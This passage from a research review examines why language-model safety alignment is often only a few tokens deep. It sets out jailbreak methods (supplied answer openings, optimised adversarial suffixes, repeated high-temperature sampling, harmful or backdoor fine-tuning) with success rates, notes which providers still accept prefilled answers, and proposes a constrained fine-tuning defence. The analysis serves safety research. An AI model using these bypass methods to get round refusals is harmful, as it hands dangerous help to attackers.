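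$$\|A\|_F^2 < 2\epsilon,$$

where the left side is the sum of the squared entries.

In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient on the correct token's score (its logit) has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the gradient has size 0.95. For a later word with probability 0.99, it is only 0.01. Training therefore mainly changes how answers begin, because the base model can already complete a refusal. The DPO gradient contains similar terms for the tokens of both the refusal and the harmful answer, and each term is also bounded by $1 - p$.

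The theorem extends this from a single step to a fixed number of steps. Each update weakens the consistency slightly, but if the steps are small enough, the late probabilities stay within any chosen distance of the base model's. The small steps explain part of this result, since any model whose weights move little enough will stay near its starting point. The theorem also assumes that training succeeds at the early tokens. Beyond these assumptions, it shows that near certainty makes late probabilities harder to move.

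It is less clear how well this describes real models, because the paper measured late-token probabilities of about 0.5. At $\epsilon$ = 0.5 the bound gives only $\|A\|_F^2 < 1$, which is true of any softmax. Fine-tuning puts a pressure of 0.5 on such a token, roughly half of that on the unlikely first word. A refusal can run to hundreds of tokens, and the effect of that many late tokens at 0.5 would not be negligible compared with that of a few early ones, even if some of their effects cancel out. The paper describes its measurements as support for a "soft" version of the assumption.

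The idea applies better to kinds of answer than to exact tokens. After "I cannot", a model might divide its probability between "help", "assist" and "provide", so no word is near certain even though most continuations are refusals. Young notes that harm depends on meaning, so a harmful answer could be settled while its wording is still open. Training on the late part of a refusal may then change its wording a lot without teaching the model anything about when to refuse. But the theorem does not cover this version, since its proof depends on individual tokens being near certain.

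Other work supports the broader premise that an opening narrows what follows. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured how many plausible next tokens a model effectively has at each point, which they call the branching factor. A model choosing evenly among four tokens has a branching factor of 4. In most of their tests on Llama models, the branching factor fell as the answer went on. It was two to five times lower in aligned models than in base models, and the gap was widest at the start, where it could be as large as 1.2 for an aligned model and 12 for a base model.

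Yang and colleagues also gave base models a short opening in the style of an aligned model, and the branching factor dropped quickly. Their main tasks included exam questions, news and stories but did not focus on harmful requests, so the results do not show how a model would continue an answer to such a request. They also found that unexpected text in the middle of an answer raises the branching factor again. An interruption can therefore break the tendency toward consistency, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* exploits this by inserting short harmful passages into refusals.

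### What the training examples leave out

Supervised fine-tuning can leave a model vulnerable to harmful openings even if the gradients stay large throughout each refusal. The training answers are refusals from the first word, so their late tokens never follow harmful text, and the model learns only how refusals continue. Qi and colleagues' informal explanation covers this case directly.

DPO is harder to explain this way, because each training pair includes a harmful answer. Training lowers the probability of that answer's tokens, including late ones that follow a long stretch of harmful text, without the model having to produce the answer itself. Young lists DPO among the methods the theory covers, but the gradient theorem averages over the model's own answers, while DPO in its usual form trains on a fixed set of pairs.

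DPO was derived as another way to solve the RLHF problem, which is the usual reason for treating the two methods alike. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that they are equivalent only under an assumption that can fail when the starting model strongly prefers the worse answer. DPO's loss can then keep falling while the trained model still prefers the worse answer, and the gradient weakens as the model approaches the point where the preference would reverse. A base model that complies with most harmful requests could be in that position.

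DPO could produce shallow alignment for a different reason. Its loss depends on how far training has widened the log-probability gap between the whole preferred answer and the whole rejected one, regardless of which tokens widened it. As the gap widens, the gradient shrinks. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) calculates that once the gap has widened by $C$, the effective learning rate is at most about $e^{-\beta C}$, where $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. In principle, training could widen the gap through the first tokens and then change the later ones very little.

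However, changing the opening alone may not shrink the DPO gradient much. Suppose training raises the probability of opening with a refusal from 0.3 to 0.99 and lowers that of opening with compliance from 0.7 to 0.01. This creates a log-ratio gap of ln(0.99 / 0.3) + ln(0.7 / 0.01) ≈ 5.4 between the two answers. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the factor that scales the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.37, so the later tokens still receive almost three quarters of the original signal.

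More seriously, ordinary DPO pairs contain no example of an answer that starts harmfully and then refuses. Lowering the probability of one harmful continuation moves that probability to other continuations, which could give the same instructions in different words. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* similarly argues that DPO does not explicitly penalise answers outside its training pairs and may even make some of them more likely. So a model can receive a strong training signal deep in a harmful answer and still not learn to stop.

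The argument that training necessarily produces shallow alignment because harmful openings are rare applies only when the model learns solely from answers it writes itself. If the training data or the objective includes harmful openings from another source, the model can get a training signal at later positions, even if it would rarely begin that way itself. Young's remedy, which penalizes the model for failing to return to refusal after such openings, relies on this.

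### Early signals in preference data

The reward may also depend more on the beginning of an answer than on the rest. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) took datasets of paired answers in which one is marked as better, cut off the ends of the answers and trained reward models on what was left. They then measured how often each model scored the better answer higher on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons.

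On one dataset, Skywork, training on the first 40% of each answer gave 76.4% overall accuracy, compared with 75.9% for full answers. Training on only the first quarter lowered accuracy on the safety comparisons from 82.2% to 80.3%, and on ordinary chat from 80.7% to 59.8%. A refusal is easy to recognise from its opening, while the quality of a chat answer may depend on what comes later.

The safety result was weaker on the other two datasets, where keeping only the first quarter of each answer lowered performance by about 6.5 percentage points. A quarter of an answer can also be far more than the first few tokens. For a 325-token refusal, it would be about 81 tokens.

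Qi, Qiu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on shortened Skywork answers. In a general test of answer quality that corrects for length, training on the first half of each answer gave a win rate of 25.2%, slightly above the 24.9% for full answers. Training on the first quarter gave 21.1%, slightly below the model's rate before this training. A separate DPO model, tested on ordinary instructions with no special focus on safety, diverged most from its starting model at the first tokens and less as the answer went on. The concentration of changes in the first tokens thus seems to be partly a general feature of preference training.

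These results partly support Young's premise, since the opening often reveals which answer the judges preferred. But they describe the answers in the datasets, where an answer that opens with a refusal usually remains one. A reward model trained on such pairs may have little basis for scoring an answer that complies for twenty tokens and then stops. Young recognises that a reward model can have a harm horizon left over from its training data that differs from the point at which harm is actually determined.

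### Position or decision

Bach and colleagues give two reasons, both based on gradients, why early tokens should receive more training. First, early tokens depend on less preceding text, so their gradients are stronger, while the gradients of later tokens are diluted as they pass through more context. Second, early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parts of the network that process them receive gradients from many terms of the loss. On this account, safety training starts to change the whole answer, but the training signal runs out before the change is complete.

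The first reason is doubtful for transformers, the kind of network these models use. When a transformer predicts a late token, it can use any earlier token directly, and the prediction passes through the same number of layers as the first token's. The second reason holds for a model's internal representation of early text, but the same weights process early and late tokens.

Base models predict late tokens well, often better than early ones, even though pre-training uses the same token-by-token loss. This is evidence against a general weakness at late positions. When Qi and colleagues trained on answers that begin harmfully and then refuse, the same kind of loss did change the later positions, so what earlier training had lacked was the right examples.

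Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size at each position, but their main evidence is the falling KL divergence and the tokens that are still likely under the base model, both of which are also consistent with the other explanations. They also say that misalignment accumulates along the answer, using a formula that sums the earlier divergences between the aligned and base models. This formula treats divergence from the base model as an error, even though safety training is supposed to produce it. Direct measurements of gradients would be more informative. Qi and colleagues made some during harmful fine-tuning and found the largest gradients at the first few tokens, but the model also predicted those tokens worst, so the result doesn't show that position was the cause.

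*ShallowDefend* partly tests Young's theory, because its models commit to a decision before they reply. As the theory would suggest, training mainly changed the text up to and including that decision rather than the reply. But that text also comes first, so the result does not fully show whether training changed it more because of the decision or because of its position.

One of the paper's two rewards makes the harm horizon almost exact, because it checks only that the written decision is correct and that the reply is not empty. With this reward, the average share of safe replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 66.3% to 90.4% across five tests of attacks spread over several messages. The paper also reports that training only the tokens up to the decision is enough to change the reply, because the model then continues in line with its decision.

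## How attacks change the opening of an answer

If refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens, an attacker only has to make the answer start differently. The attacker can write the opening, optimise the request so the model is likely to begin by agreeing, or sample answers until one starts without a refusal. Qi and colleagues tested all three on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which almost never gives a harmful answer to a plain request.

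| Attack | Test requests | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied opening, 5 tokens | Harmful HEx-PHI | 42.1% |
| Supplied opening, 10 tokens | Harmful HEx-PHI | 51.5% |
| Supplied opening, 20 tokens | Harmful HEx-PHI | 56.1% |
| Supplied opening, 40 tokens | Harmful HEx-PHI | 57.0% |
| Optimised input | HEx-PHI | 36.5% |
| Optimised input | AdvBench | 65.6% |
| Sampling | HEx-PHI | 54.9% |
| Sampling | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% |

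Each figure is the mean of three runs. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are the sets of requests used in the papers that introduced the last two attacks. The table is not a ranking of the attacks, because the sampling attack tries each request many times and is scored on the most harmful answer.

### Supplying the opening

Llama received a request and the first 5, 10, 20 or 40 tokens of the matching harmful answer from Harmful HEx-PHI, then wrote the rest.

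The success rate rises quickly and then flattens. It rises from near zero to 42.1% over the first five tokens, or more than eight percentage points per token. The next five tokens add about two points each, the ten after that add about half a point each, and the last twenty add almost nothing.

To see why, let $r_t$ be the chance that the model turns to a refusal at position $t$, given that everything before it is harmful. After $k$ supplied tokens, the chance that the model never turns back is

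$$\prod_{t > k} (1 - r_t)$$

Supplying $k$ tokens removes the first $k$ factors from this product. If the model is likely to refuse only at the first few positions, the later factors are close to 1, so most of the effect comes from removing the first few.

The published rates allow a rough estimate of $r_t$. Suppose that harmful text has the same effect on what follows whether the model wrote it or received it. The success rate after five supplied tokens should then equal the rate after ten, multiplied by the chance that the model gets through tokens six to ten without turning back. That chance is 42.1 / 51.5, or about 82%, so the model turns back at one of those five positions 18% of the time. The same calculation works for the later intervals:

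| Positions | Chance of turning back | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 | 18% | 4% |
| 11 to 20 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 21 to 40 | 2% | 0.08% |

The last row is based on a difference of 0.9 points, which is smaller than the variation between runs, so the true value could be zero. The decline is still clear, because if the chance of refusing had stayed at 4% per token, more than half of the answers would have turned into refusals within twenty tokens.

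A longer opening also gives the model more of the answer's content, so part of the rise may come from this help rather than from fewer chances to refuse. If so, the estimates above are too high.

The curve levels off at 57%. The other 43% may include vague, off-topic or incorrect answers as well as refusals, since none of these count as successes. The base model reached only 68.6% when it wrote the whole answer itself. This suggests that a model that never refused would fall well short of 100%, though the comparison is loose because the base model had no harmful opening to build on.

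The average may also hide differences between requests. Llama might almost always continue the answer for some requests and almost never for others, however long the opening. Its alignment would then be deep for the second group, but a flat average curve would not show this.

This attack requires control over the start of the answer. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer has that control, because their software assembles the text that the model continues. Users of a hosted model have it only if the provider offers it. The attack takes about as much computation as generating one ordinary answer and requires no search or training.

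### Optimising the request

An attacker who cannot write part of the model's answer can still influence how it begins by adding an adversarial suffix to the request. An automated search finds the suffix, which is often meaningless to a reader. The attacker wants a complete harmful answer, but the search usually maximises only the probability that the answer opens with a few words of agreement.

An attack only needs to target the opening of an answer because a model with shallow safety alignment often continues a harmful answer once it has begun. Suppose an agreeing opening has a probability of 0.0001, and a harmful remainder has a probability of 0.5 after that opening. The model then gives a harmful answer once in 20,000 attempts on average. If an attack raises the probability of the opening to 0.8, the rate rises to 40%, even though the attack did not target the harmful remainder.

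Suppose instead that the model has deep safety alignment, and the probability that it continues with harmful content after an agreeable opening is only 0.02. If the same search still produces that opening 80% of the time, the attack succeeds 1.6% of the time. To do better, the attacker would need a string that also keeps the model from refusing at many later positions, which is harder to find and requires a longer target answer. The attacker can write a few words of agreement without special knowledge, but may not be able to write the longer target, because it would include the harmful content they want from the model.

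Qi and colleagues tested GCG, a well-known attack of this kind, on HEx-PHI. It succeeded for 36.5% of requests, a lower rate than even the shortest supplied opening achieved. Some gap is expected, because GCG has to search for a way to make the opening likely, while an attacker who supplies the opening guarantees it. If an agreeing opening leads to a harmful answer as often as five harmful tokens do, GCG must have produced such an opening for about 87% of requests. If it does so 57% of the time, the rate on the flat part of the curve, the figure would be 64%.

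These estimates assume that the string affects only the opening. But the string remains in the input while the model writes the entire answer, so it may also make later refusals less likely, even though the attacker optimised it only for a short target. The experiment does not separate this effect from the effect on the opening.

The success rate on AdvBench was 65.6%, nearly 30 points higher for the same model and attack. Qi and colleagues do not explain the difference. It is larger than most differences between attacks in the table, which is a good reason not to compare success rates from different sets of requests.

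GCG needs the model's weights, because the search uses gradients to find promising changes to the string. Anyone who can send the model a request can then use the finished string. Most of the effort is therefore in the search, and an attacker can reuse the string for as long as it works, though it often stops working. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) note in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that attacks through the request can be brittle and need adapting to new model versions.

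### Sampling until a refusal fails

A model does not have to be manipulated at all if its refusal opening is only very likely and not certain. Suppose that 1% of its answers to a harmful request begin without a refusal. Over 100 independent draws, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Although the model will nearly always refuse when asked once, asking 100 times will more often than not produce at least one answer that isn't a refusal.

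The sampling temperature can shorten the wait. A model computes a score $s_i$ for each possible token, and the sampling procedure divides the scores by the temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities. The odds between two tokens are then

$$\frac{P(i)}{P(j)} = e^{(s_i - s_j)/T}$$

Doubling $T$ halves the exponent, so the new odds are the square root of the old ones. If the odds of refusing were 99 to 1, they become about 10 to 1, and the chance of an opening without a refusal rises from 1% to 9%. Ten draws now give a 62% chance of at least one such opening, almost the same as 100 draws gave before.

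With more than two tokens, the effect can be larger. If ten different tokens share the original 1% equally, doubling the temperature raises their combined probability to 24%. But many tokens are improbable because they make no sense, and the higher temperature also applies to every later token, so an answer that avoids a refusal this way may turn into nonsense.

After getting past the refusal opening, the attacker also needs the rest of the answer to be harmful. If 57% of the answers without a refusal opening are harmful, the chance of a harmful answer is 0.57% per draw instead of 1%, and 44% over 100 draws instead of 63%. If the model returned to refusing in 95% of those cases, the chance over 100 draws would be only 5%. Deep safety alignment would therefore protect against repeated sampling even if the refusal opening failed just as often.

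Qi and colleagues attribute the success of repeated sampling and the other two attacks to shallow alignment. Their experimental evidence for a shared cause is that training the model to recover from harmful openings made all three attacks succeed less often.

In one test, sampling with varied settings succeeded for 54.9% of HEx-PHI requests and 84.3% of MaliciousInstruct requests. The ordinary harmfulness rate was a poor predictor of this, because a test that samples only from the most probable tokens can entirely miss an answer opening that has a 1% probability.

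An average rate can also mislead by hiding differences between requests. Suppose a model gives harmful answers in 1% of samples across 100 different requests. If each request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, sampling each one 100 times will produce a harmful answer to about 63 of them. If one request always gets a harmful answer and the other 99 never do, the average is the same, but repeated sampling succeeds for only one request. Testing each request repeatedly can distinguish the two cases.

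As a baseline for their tests of supplied openings, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sent each of 179 harmful requests to the models 115 times with no supplied opening, using the models' default sampling settings. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with openly available weights, gave at least one harmful response to 83% of the requests. If every request had the same chance of getting a harmful response on each attempt, that chance would be only about 1.5%, and if the chances varied between requests, the average would be higher.

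The result illustrates repeated sampling but is not a clean test of shallow alignment, because a reasoning model reasons at length before it answers. Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marked one in a thousand safe responses as harmful, about 11% of requests would get at least one false mark in 115 tries. Struppek and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring two judge models to agree.

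Anyone who can send the same request many times can use repeated sampling. The compute required grows with the number of answers, and the attacker also has to find the harmful ones among the refusals. Raising the temperature requires control over sampling. People who run a model on their own computer have that control, but a hosting company can withhold it.

### Open-weight models in 2026

Llama-2-7B-Chat is old and small. Struppek and colleagues tested 50 model configurations from six developers, all with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. They used 23 kinds of supplied opening, with five versions of each per request. The requests came from ClearHarm, a collection of requests that models should clearly refuse, focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Supplied openings led every model to produce harmful responses.

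The study reports two success rates for each model. The first is the share of requests that succeeded with the kind of opening that worked best on that model, and the second is the share that succeeded with at least one of the 115 openings. Among the large recent models, the first rate was 74% for GLM-4.7 and more than 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and the version of Qwen3-Next without a reasoning stage. The second rate approached 100% for nearly all models. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones in the same family.

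The judges saw the request and what the model wrote, but not the supplied opening, so they could not count the researchers' harmful text as the model's own. The baseline without supplied openings used the same number of attempts, so the comparison is fair despite the generous counting.

Two reasoning models resisted better. For the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, the best single kind of general-purpose opening succeeded for about 32% of requests, and all of them together for 75%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave harmful responses to 25% of requests when the supplied text came at the start of its reasoning. It usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. This protection depended on the reasoning. When the attack bypassed it, at least 99% of requests produced harmful responses. Openings tailored to each model also overcame much of the resistance, succeeding for 92.2%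 of requests to GPT-OSS-120B and 54.8% to the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next.

Three other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, typically put the harmful content in their reasoning and then often refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these responses as successful attacks because the reasoning contained organised instructions or working code. That is the right choice when the model runs on the attacker's own computer, where the reasoning is visible, but a hosting company that hid the reasoning would show its users only the refusal.

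It is unclear from the study how much of this vulnerability comes from shallow alignment. Across six large model configurations, openings that agreed briefly and in general terms succeeded for an average of only 19.6% of requests, even with five attempts per request. They should have worked much more often if an attack only had to get past the first few tokens, so the models must often have refused after an opening that agreed.

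The more successful openings were more elaborate. Besides moving the model past the point where it would normally begin a refusal, they may also have made the request look more acceptable or supplied a detailed plan for the answer. Struppek and colleagues did not vary the length of the openings systematically, so their results do not show how many tokens deep the safety of these models is. Repeating the 2024 test on these models, with 5, 10, 20 and 40 tokens of the same harmful answers, would give better evidence of that depth.

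They also acknowledge that the success rates are a limited measure of real harm. Most of the requests asked for general information and needed little reasoning, and nobody checked whether the answers were factually correct. Bypassing the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B lowered its score on a set of mathematics problems by between 10 and 54 percentage points, from a normal score of 96.2%. An attacker who needs difficult technical work may therefore get worse help than the success rate implies. However, most supplied openings lowered Qwen3-Next's score on the same problems only slightly or not at all.

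Later models remain vulnerable. Beijing-based Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 as its most capable open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company had reduced the model's ability to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI, the non-profit research institute behind the February study, tested the model in November 2026.

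In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they supplied the same short opening for every answer, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests, which is the highest rate they measured rather than an average over attacks.

The model's 99.7% refusal rate for direct requests was almost no help in predicting how it would behave once someone else had started its answer. The result does not show whether Moonshot succeeded in reducing the model's cyber ability, since a model can try to help with a task it does badly. A loss of ability would be harder to bypass than a refusal, because starting the model's answer cannot give it a skill it lacks.

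Because one text worked across requests, once somebody has found it, others can use it without any expertise. FAR.AI had similarly pointed out in *Security Stress Test* that low-skill attackers can reuse a fixed attack text against another open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and that the developer cannot patch copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

Some closed models are much more expensive to break. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend on a reliable method for getting help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it found no method costing less than about $14,000 that worked across requests. The cost varied more than a hundredfold among the four models it tested, so keeping weights private does not by itself make a model expensive to attack. These figures also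 don't measure the depth of a model's alignment, because the provider of a closed model can add filters that check requests and answers. Someone who downloads an open model can leave such filters out.

### Which providers accept supplied openings

Developers have ordinary reasons to supply the opening of an answer. They can start it with the first line of a program to get code without an introduction, or with the beginning of a sentence so that the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter. Providers have therefore offered this as a feature, though their rules for it now differ.

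Anthropic has withdrawn support for supplied openings from its newer models. In October 2025, an Anthropic developer guide still described the feature, with examples for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, does not support it, according to the *Claude Platform release notes*. The company's current technical reference, *Create a Message*, still describes the feature for models that support it and says that other models return an error.

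The restriction also applies when customers reach the models through other companies' cloud services. Agno, which makes software for AI agents, says in its release note *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support supplied openings. Agno applies the same workaround on Amazon's and Google's platforms.

DeepSeek still lets users force the model to start its answer with text they supply. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* documents this as a test feature and includes a field for using it with the model's thinking mode. Huawei Cloud, which hosts DeepSeek's models, documents the same kind of feature on a page it updated in August 2026, using DeepSeek-V3.2 as the example.

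The evidence is less direct for Mistral, a French developer. *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, a documentation page for LiteLLM, a software library that connects to many providers, lists Mistral, DeepSeek and Anthropic as letting users supply the opening of an answer. The list is out of date for Anthropic's newer models, so it may be out of date for Mistral too.

A provider's rule on whether users may supply the opening of an answer matters most when the weights are private, because the provider then controls every way of using the model. With open weights, a ban would stop only the people who cannot run the model themselves. That is still a large group for the largest models, since 3 trillion parameters at four bits each take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most people who want to use such a model need a hosting company, and each company decides for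 itself whether to allow supplied openings.

Anthropic has also restricted sampling. According to its release notes, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a customer changes the temperature or the limits on which tokens the model may choose. In August 2026, the company removed these settings from the main functions of its Python library. Customers can no longer raise the chance of an opening without a refusal by changing the temperature, but they can still send the same request repeatedly. If that chance were 1% per draw, they would have a 63% chance of getting at least one such opening in 100 draws.

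## Why a little fine-tuning removes refusals

A little fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals. Unlike supplying an opening, optimising a request or sampling repeatedly, it changes the model's weights. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Before training, the model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of HEx-PHI requests. The rate rose to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Each step used up to 64 examples, so six steps amount to a few passes through the data.

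### Loss, gradient and divergence at each position

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is a sum over the tokens of the answer:

$$-\log P_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the model being fine-tuned. Because the loss is a sum over token positions, Qi and colleagues could measure each position separately. At the start of training, the first few tokens of the harmful answers had much higher loss and much larger gradients than the later ones.

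The loss and the gradient are both large where the model gives the training token a low probability $p$, because the loss is $-\ln p$ and the gradient on the token's score is $1 - p$, as in alignment training. Suppose the aligned model gives "I" a probability of 0.99 as the first token and gives the harmful answer's first token 0.001. The loss is then 6.9, and training pushes the harmful token's score up with a strength of 0.999 and the score of "I" down with a strength of 0.99. Fifty tokens into the harmful answer, the model might already give the next training token a probability of 0.5. The loss there is 0.69, the upward push is 0.5, and the downward push is spread over many other tokens.

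The gradients from the first few tokens also tend to point in the same direction across examples. Nearly every harmful answer in the data trains the model to say "I cannot" less often at the start, while the later tokens depend on the subject of the request. This shared direction would help the early changes add up from one example to the next, but a plot of average gradient size does not show direction.

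Qi and colleagues also had the partly fine-tuned model answer the HEx-PHI requests, and measured its KL divergence from the original aligned model at each token position. After a few fine-tuning steps, the two models differed far more at the first tokens than at later ones. Training had little to change at the later tokens because the aligned model would already continue a harmful answer in much the same way once it had begun.

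A steady shift in a model's scores produces a curve with a sudden-looking jump, like the one here from 22.4% to 76.4%. In log-odds, the success rate rose by 2.4 during that jump, compared with 2.9 over the two steps before it and 0.8 over the two steps after.

The opening may not account for the whole effect. If fine-tuning had changed only the opening, the success rate should have been about 57%, where it levelled off with supplied openings, but it was 87.9%. Six steps of fine-tuning may also have made the model less likely to switch to a refusal later in the answer, or the fine-tuned model may write openings that suit it better than the supplied ones did.

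### Harmless data

Fine-tuning can also reduce refusals when nobody intends it to. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Samsum, a dataset for summarising chat conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. The rate rose to 15.4% when they instead used a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and to 3.3% when they used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

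Most of the increase in harmful answers came early in training. In one run on Samsum, the rate reached 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% after more than 600. The gradients were again largest at the first few tokens, although the data contained nothing to refuse. Chat models learn to begin helpful answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in these datasets begin with the summary or the query itself. Fine-tuning therefore greatly changes how answers begin, and Qi and colleagues suggest that this also changes how refusals begin.

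They present this as a hypothesis, and one of their control experiments supports part of it. They raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, a common precaution called warm-up, and otherwise trained as usual. With warm-up, the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning on Samsum was 3.8% instead of 23.4%, and the summaries were just as good. Large early steps therefore cause most of the increase in harmful answers, but the experiment does not show that they do so by changing the first tokens.

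Fine-tuning on the same three datasets had little effect on Gemma, with rates between 2.0% and 2.9%. This may be due to its learning rate, which was a quarter of Llama's, rather than to Gemma itself.

More recently, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much greater damage in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned newer models on 100 random examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. The share of harmful answers on HEx-PHI rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For two versions of the Llama model with extra safety training, it rose from zero to 85.7% and 59.6%.

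This training also weakened the models' other abilities. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, and after 5,000 examples it was 28.0%, close to the 25% that guessing would give. A model damaged in this way can look dangerous because it no longer refuses, yet be much less able to help anyone do harm. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that modify a model, therefore requires tampered models to keep their abilities. Qwen is the clearer example of a model that lost its refusals but largely kept its abilities, since its MMLU score fell by less than five points.

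Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, weakened refusals far less. The same 100 examples left Llama at 2.4% and Qwen at 4.5%. When *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify news articles, the model's rate of harmful answers on the benchmark HarmBench rose only from 7% to 8%. The risk from harmless data therefore depends heavily on how the model is trained. But more data can still weaken refusals, even with LoRA. Training on 5,000 Alpaca examples brought Llama to 44.8%.

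Choosing the fine-tuning examples carefully gives only limited protection. An earlier explanation was that refusals are lost because of a minority of harmless examples whose gradients resemble those of harmful ones. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama on the 100 harmless examples with the least similar gradients, the rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random sample.

Guo and colleagues argue that the model still detects harmful requests after such training, but that this no longer leads it to refuse. They converted the model's intermediate states at the first position of the answer into word scores, as if each state were the final one. Scores for refusal words still rose through the layers, but those for compliant words rose earlier and higher. After the 100-example training, ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero. Starting the answer with a phrase such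 as "I'm sorry" lowered the rate of harmful answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in one of the Llama versions with extra safety training and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other.

The last result is weaker evidence than Guo and colleagues think, because starting a base model's answer with a refusal also prevents most harmful answers, even though base models have no safety training to preserve.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations from earlier research that do not involve token positions: safety may depend on a small share of the weights; models may revert towards what they learned in pre-training, which used far more data than alignment; and the damage may depend on how similar the fine-tuning data is to the alignment data. These could all be true alongside the first-token explanation.

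### An objective that protects the opening

If fine-tuning removes refusals by changing the first few tokens, then limiting change at those tokens should preserve them. Training a model beforehand to recover from harmful openings only partly prevents the damage, so Qi and colleagues also designed a new fine-tuning objective to test this idea:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

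$D$ is the fine-tuning data, $P_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before fine-tuning, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. The number $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the objective limits change at position $t$.

The gradient shows more clearly what this does. Let $\Delta_t = \log P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which is negative once training has made the token more likely than it was. The gradient at position $t$ is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a weight:

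$$w_t = 2\,\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t)$$

At the start, $\Delta_t$ is zero and the weight is 1, so training proceeds as usual. As the token becomes more likely, the weight shrinks, so training does less to raise the token's probability further.

Suppose a token's log-probability has risen by 3, making it about 20 times as likely as before. With $\beta_t = 2$, the weight is $2\sigma(-6)$, or about 0.005, so training at that token has almost stopped. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, the weight is $2\sigma(-0.3)$, or about 0.85, so training continues nearly as before. The weight falls to one half when the token is $3^{1/\beta_t}$ times as likely as it was originally. The table shows both quantities for the values that Qi and colleagues chose.

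| Position | β | Weight after a rise of 3 | Growth in probability that halves the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 9 times |
| 2 to 5 | 2 | 0.005 | 1.7 times |
| 6 onwards | 0.1 | 0.85 | 59,000 times |

As $\beta_t$ approaches zero, the loss at position $t$ becomes ordinary cross-entropy plus a constant that training cannot affect. When $\beta_t$ is very large, the loss approaches $2\max(\Delta_t, 0)$, which is zero when the token is at least as likely as in the aligned model. If every token can occur in the data at that position, the loss in this second case is lowest only when the fine-tuned and aligned models give every token the same probability. Probabilities add up to one, so making one token more likely makes at least one other less likely, which increases the loss.

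Intermediate values of $\beta_t$ slow change without preventing it. If each training step raises a token's log-probability in proportion to the token's weight, then at $\beta_t = 2$ each further rise of 1 takes about seven times as many steps as the one before. Training on later tokens can also change the opening, because the model uses the same parameters for every token.

The objective needs no safety examples and no judgement about which training examples are harmful. It treats every answer the same way.

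### Results for Llama and Gemma

Qi and colleagues tested the objective on three harmful datasets and the three harmless ones. The first harmful dataset was the 100 harmful examples, the second taught the model to see itself as completely obedient, and the third planted a backdoor, which makes the model comply when a request contains a secret phrase. Before fine-tuning, both models gave harmful answers to fewer than 2% of requests in every test.

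| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
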